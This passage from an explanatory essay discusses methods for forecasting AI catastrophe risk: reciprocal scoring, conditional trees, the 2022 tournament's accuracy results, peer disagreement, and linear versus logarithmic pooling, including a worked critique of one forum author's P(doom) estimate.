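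ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with those of superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports superforecasters' complaints that many of its questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where access to data matters more than judgement. One added that if enough AI systems take the test, "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and has an interest in the comparison, but the point about chance is sound. It also applies to people. Some of the thousands who enter a tournament will do well by luck, so a good record is better evidence of skill if the person keeps it up on new questions.

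Forecasters can also give conditional probabilities, such as the chance of catastrophe if governments restrict AI by 2030 and the chance if they don't. Only one of the two conditions will come about, so nobody can score the other forecast. The difference between the two probabilities also may not be the effect of the restrictions. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Reciprocal Scoring* with the example of mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster may be convinced that mandates save lives and still predict more deaths under a mandate, because governments are more likely to impose one when many people are dying. Similarly, somebody might give catastrophe a 12% chance with restrictions and 8% without them, and still think that restrictions help, because governments are more likely to act if AI looks dangerous.

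McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried to find near-term questions that bear more closely on extinction. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, named events that would change their estimate a lot, and said what it would be after each event. A conditional tree is a diagram of such answers, in which the events are branching points leading to the final outcome. The team turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year, or cause one of several similar harms.

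Eight superforecasters then rated the questions by their value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to change their estimate. A question about an alarming event can have a low value if the event is very unlikely. For example, someone who puts the risk at 1% might raise it to 50% after an event with a one-in-1,000 chance. They would expect the answer to change their estimate by only about 0.1 percentage points on average, because the estimate will almost certainly stay near 1%. A question with a 20% chance of raising their estimate to 3%, and an 80% chance of lowering it to 0.5%, has an average change of 0.8 points.

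The interview questions due to resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions about AI on forecasting websites. The most informative was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and people would fail to respond effectively. Knowing the answer would resolve only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.3% for the best of the popular questions.

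Eight people are a small sample, and they made some of their estimates very quickly. The ratings measure how much forecasters expect to change their minds, not whether the change would bring them closer to the truth. A forecaster with a bad theory of AI risk could find a question highly informative because the theory gives the answer too much weight. Following up with the forecasters from 2030, as McCaslin and colleagues suggest, would test their consistency but not their theories.

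### Scoring forecasters against one another

Reciprocal scoring doesn't depend on the outcome of the event. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into two groups that don't communicate, and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast, with larger prizes for closer predictions.

Karger and colleagues explain the incentive with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win only if they all give the same answer. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling, and in each case none of them would gain by giving a different answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful modelling, and expect it to lead everyone to the same figure, they can match her only by doing it too.

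In one experiment, forecasters randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes. Both groups were more accurate than a third with no incentive to be accurate. In another study, superforecasters used the method to rank 13 US government policies by their effect on COVID-19 deaths, and the researchers judged that the ranking held up well in hindsight.

The method has known weaknesses. Forecasters may copy a bias they expect in the other group, be lazy, or leave out a fact they think the others have missed. Karger and colleagues propose large teams as a remedy for the last problem, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%.

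Large teams don't help when the disagreement is about an argument that everybody has read. A superforecaster who is persuaded by the case for AI catastrophe, but knows that most colleagues aren't, will score better by submitting the colleagues' low figure. The experiment used questions that had answers, so it could show that reciprocal scoring works when good forecasters tend to be right. For extinction, the method carefully measures what good forecasters believe but doesn't penalize any error they share.

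Forecasts of other people's answers are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel predicted what share of its members would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The average expert's prediction was 23%, which the institute at first described as a 23% chance of rapid progress, though it later corrected its wording. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that the expected share and the probability can differ even for an ideal reasoner. For example, a candidate who is expected to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

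### Practice on other subjects

People can improve their calibration by answering hundreds of questions on history or geography and comparing their confidence with how often they were right. They learn what being 70% or 90% sure feels like, but not how to distinguish a one in 100 chance from one in 1,000, because checking such small probabilities would take thousands of questions. Remembering a date is also a different task from judging a theory about machines that don't exist yet.

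Good calibration overall can hide poor calibration on one subject. A forecaster who gave 10% to each of 200 events, 20 of which happened, would look perfectly calibrated. But if 100 of those events were about AI, and 18 of them happened compared with two of the other 100, the forecaster's 10% estimates for AI were little more than half the observed rate of 18%.

Knowledge of AI doesn't guarantee forecasting skill. Grace and colleagues say that, as far as they know, the AI researchers they survey have no unusual skill at forecasting in general, and that when respondents give very different answers to a question, few of them can be close to the truth. They still think AI researchers can contribute to forecasts, alongside trends in hardware and capabilities, economic analysis and specialist forecasters.

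### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 172 questions, 38 of which had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on these, and the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

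The groups performed about equally well overall, but not on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results that AI systems later achieved. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
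| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Each of the four results alone favours the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If the results were independent, together they would favour it by about 65 to 1. But rapid progress in language models explains all four, so the combined ratio is probably much closer to that of a single result.

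On climate technology, by contrast, both groups predicted too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts' estimate was again further off. The superforecasters therefore predicted less technological change than the experts in both fields, which made them more accurate than the experts on climate technology but less accurate on AI.

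Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These formulas were hard to beat because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than choosing the better group would have. The median may have beaten the no-change formula but didn't beat the trend formula.

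### From errors about AI progress to errors about catastrophe

Superforecasters who underestimated AI progress may also have underestimated the danger. An AI catastrophe of the kind Carlsmith describes requires very capable systems, so anyone who expects them too late will assign too little probability to catastrophe by any early date. The same habit of mind could also have shaped both estimates. If superforecasters give AI extinction a low probability mainly because the world usually changes slowly, their underestimates of AI progress are evidence that this reason is weaker than they thought.

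But correcting the first error may not change the risk estimate much. Suppose a superforecaster had given a 20% chance that very capable AI would arrive by 2050, and a 4.4% chance of catastrophe if it did, for a total risk of 0.88%. Correcting the 20% to 60% would raise the total to 2.6%. There is even less room for correction for 2100, because the sceptics in the institute's adversarial collaboration already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by then. Becoming certain of it would raise their risk estimates by only a ninth, unless earlier arrival also made the AI more dangerous, as the institute's experts expect.

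The tournament provides a more direct test because it recorded both accuracy and beliefs about risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's short-range accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks. This counts equally against dismissing the superforecasters and deferring to them, but the evidence isn't strong. The accuracy scores covered all 38 questions, so somebody could have scored well by being right about climate and nuclear weapons while being wrong about AI.

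Superforecasters also don't dismiss AI's dangers in general. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of the smaller kind of AI disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, by 2050. The median expert gave 62%. Superforecasters have also come to see AI as more important. When the Institute first asked its panel how AI would compare with past technologies, their most common choice was "technology of the decade". By the spring of 2026 it was "technology of the century". Someone who discounts superforecasters' current estimates because of what they got wrong in 2022 may be correcting for a mistake that the superforecasters have already corrected.

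The tournament's results therefore give more reason to distrust superforecasters' forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive than their view of what happens once it exists. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Disagreement between equals

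Philosophers study a simpler version of the problem, in which two people have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In David Christensen's example, two friends work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have been right equally often in the past, so neither should stay confident in their own answer. Adam Elga and others conclude from such cases that a person should give an equal's opinion the same weight as their own. Thomas Kelly disagrees because he thinks the evidence itself still counts, so whoever reasoned correctly from it should revise their opinion less than whoever made the mistake.

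Friends splitting a bill can check their answers with a calculator, and they know each other's records at this task. People who disagree about AI catastrophe have neither advantage. Elga noticed that disputes this broad involve many connected questions, so each side may think the other is wrong about most of them and stop regarding the other as an equal. That can be reasonable, but it can also be circular. Someone who decides that superforecasters are biased *because* their P(doom) is low is using the disagreement itself as the reason to ignore it. A poor record of forecasting AI benchmarks is a better reason, since it doesn't depend on who is right about catastrophe.

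Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, says that the superforecasters and the experts may both be wrong, but that their published estimates give people a common starting point from which to explain why they are more or less worried (80,000 Hours, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

### Counting an expert twice

An expert's argument and conclusion are usually not two separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a reader who puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% hears an expert's argument and judges that an argument this good is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. That raises the reader's probability to 13.6%. The expert is also very worried, which the reader would normally treat as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, raising the probability to 24%. But if the argument is the whole reason for the expert's worry,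 this second update counts the argument twice, and the reader should stay at 13.6%.

The expert's conclusion is further evidence only if it reflects something the reader hasn't already taken into account. The expert may have checked steps the reader couldn't, or know of experiments the argument leaves out. If that makes the worry 1.2 times as likely given the argument, the reader's probability should end up at about 16%.

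Double counting also happens when people publish estimates that already include other people's opinions. A person's inside view is the credence they reach through their own reasoning, while their all-things-considered view also accounts for what others think and for their own fallibility. Suppose ten people each form an all-things-considered view by giving 60% of the weight to the superforecasters' median and 40% to their own inside view. If someone then takes the plain average of these ten estimates and the superforecasters' median, the superforecasters get 7/11 of the total weight, or 64%, although their median appears to be only one of eleven separate estimates. Anyone combining estimates should therefore ask for inside views.

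### Linear and logarithmic pooling

Two common ways to combine probabilities are linear pooling, which takes their weighted average, and logarithmic pooling, which takes the weighted geometric mean of their odds. Bates used this second kind of average for the simulated risks. The two methods can give very different results when a forecaster's estimate is very low.

In a list of potential precursors of existential risk, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) combined six members' estimates for AI: 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. Samotsvety published 9.7%, the geometric mean of the odds. A plain average would be 17.3%, and the geometric mean of the probabilities would be 8.7%. The estimates also show that people who take forecasting seriously don't all give AI a low risk.

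Linear pooling, the weighted mean that gave Omar his 10%, suits someone who thinks one of the estimates comes from the right model of the world but doesn't know which. Logarithmic pooling suits someone who regards each estimate as a noisy reading of the same evidence, with odds as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. Neither method can give a result outside the range of the estimates, so neither is right when forecasters have found independent evidence pointing the same way. The two experts who rose from 5% to 15% and 20%, for example, had evidence that together justified about 46%.

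### From 3.38% to 17.42%

In August 2026, an essay on an internet forum explained why its author's P(doom) had risen from 3.38% to 17.42% in just over a year. Both figures start from an inside view. The author took eleven claims, any one of which would keep humanity safe if true, for example that AGI isn't coming soon or that a hostile superintelligence would spare us. He estimated the chance that each claim is false and multiplied these chances together. The product was 37.5% in 2025 and 42.22% in 2026.

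In 2025 he had thought that 37.5% was far too high. He cut it to allow for the many failed predictions of the end of the world, for superforecasters' low estimates, and for the silence of AI developers and government officials, who would be the first to see any danger. Together these adjustments divided his odds by about 17. In 2026 he dropped all of them except the one for superforecasters, and made that one by linear pooling, with 60% of the weight on their median of 0.88% and 40% on his own figure:

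0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% = 17.42%

Applying each year's method to each year's inside view shows where the increase came from.

| Inside view | 2025 method | 2026 method |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | 3.38% | 15.5% |
| 42.22% | 4.1% | 17.4% |

Changing his method raised his estimate by 12 or 13 points, while everything he had learned about AI in a year raised it by less than two under either method. He acknowledges this and thinks the old method was a mistake.

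Some of his reasons for the change are good. Developers and officials have now spoken about the danger, so their silence is no longer evidence against it. His treatment of failed predictions is less convincing. He argues that nobody could ever look back on a correct prediction of extinction, so our survival shows nothing. But many failed predictions were of famines or wars that would have left survivors, and their failure is some evidence of how reliable such warnings are. He also says nuclear weapons are the only other case in which leading experts warned that their own field might end humanity. Nanotechnology is another, since Eric Drexler, who did the most to promote it, warned in the 1980s that self-copying machines might destroy life on Earth.

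Choosing linear pooling matters more than any of this. With the same inputs and weights, logarithmic pooling gives 4.9%. The author calls his 60% weight largely arbitrary and says he could have pooled logarithmically, but he doesn't give the result.

| Weight on superforecasters | Linear pooling | Logarithmic pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25.7% | 11.1% |
| 60% | 17.4% | 4.9% |
| 80% | 9.1% | 2.1% |

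The result of linear pooling barely depends on how low the lower estimate is. If the superforecasters had said 0.088% instead of 0.88%, the linear result would have fallen only from 17.4% to 16.9%, while the logarithmic one would have fallen from 4.9% to 1.3%. Linear pooling is appropriate if he thinks his model has a 40% chance of being right, because if it is right, the superforecasters' figure has no bearing on the risk, but it is wrong if he thinks that both he and they are partly right.

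He also has to handle new evidence differently under the two methods. Suppose he and the superforecasters both hear an argument with a likelihood ratio of 3. With logarithmic pooling, the answer is 13.5% whether he pools before or after everybody updates. With linear pooling, updating the pooled 17.4% gives 38.7%, but pooling the updated estimates gives 29%. He can make the two linear results agree by raising the weight on his own model from 40% to 55% when he updates the estimates, since that model made the argument more likely to turn up. Someone who keeps the weights fixed from year to year will not make this correction.

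He says he cut the superforecasters' weight from 80% in 2025 to 60% partly because they gave the Olympiad result a probability of only 2.3%. If he thinks their estimates lean in a known direction, he could correct their figure before pooling it. For instance, multiplying their odds by five would turn 0.88% into 4.2%. Lowering their weight is a better response if he suspects their estimates are noisy.

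The two inputs are also probabilities of different events. The 42.22% is a probability of doom, which he takes to mean extinction or possibly some other irreversible disaster. The 0.88% is the probability that, by 2050, an AI catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. He correctly calls this a weaker condition than extinction, but it excludes a permanent loss of control in which few people die. The Forecasting Research Institute's post about the survey gives the experts' medians for this question but not the superforecasters', so it doesn't confirm the 0.88%.

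The result also depends on the forecast's date. He compares his 42.22% with a forecast for 2050, although few of the eleven claims have a deadline. According to the essay, the superforecasters' median for 2100 was 2.4%. Using that figure would raise the linear result only from 17.4% to 18.3%, but the logarithmic result from 4.9% to 8.7%.
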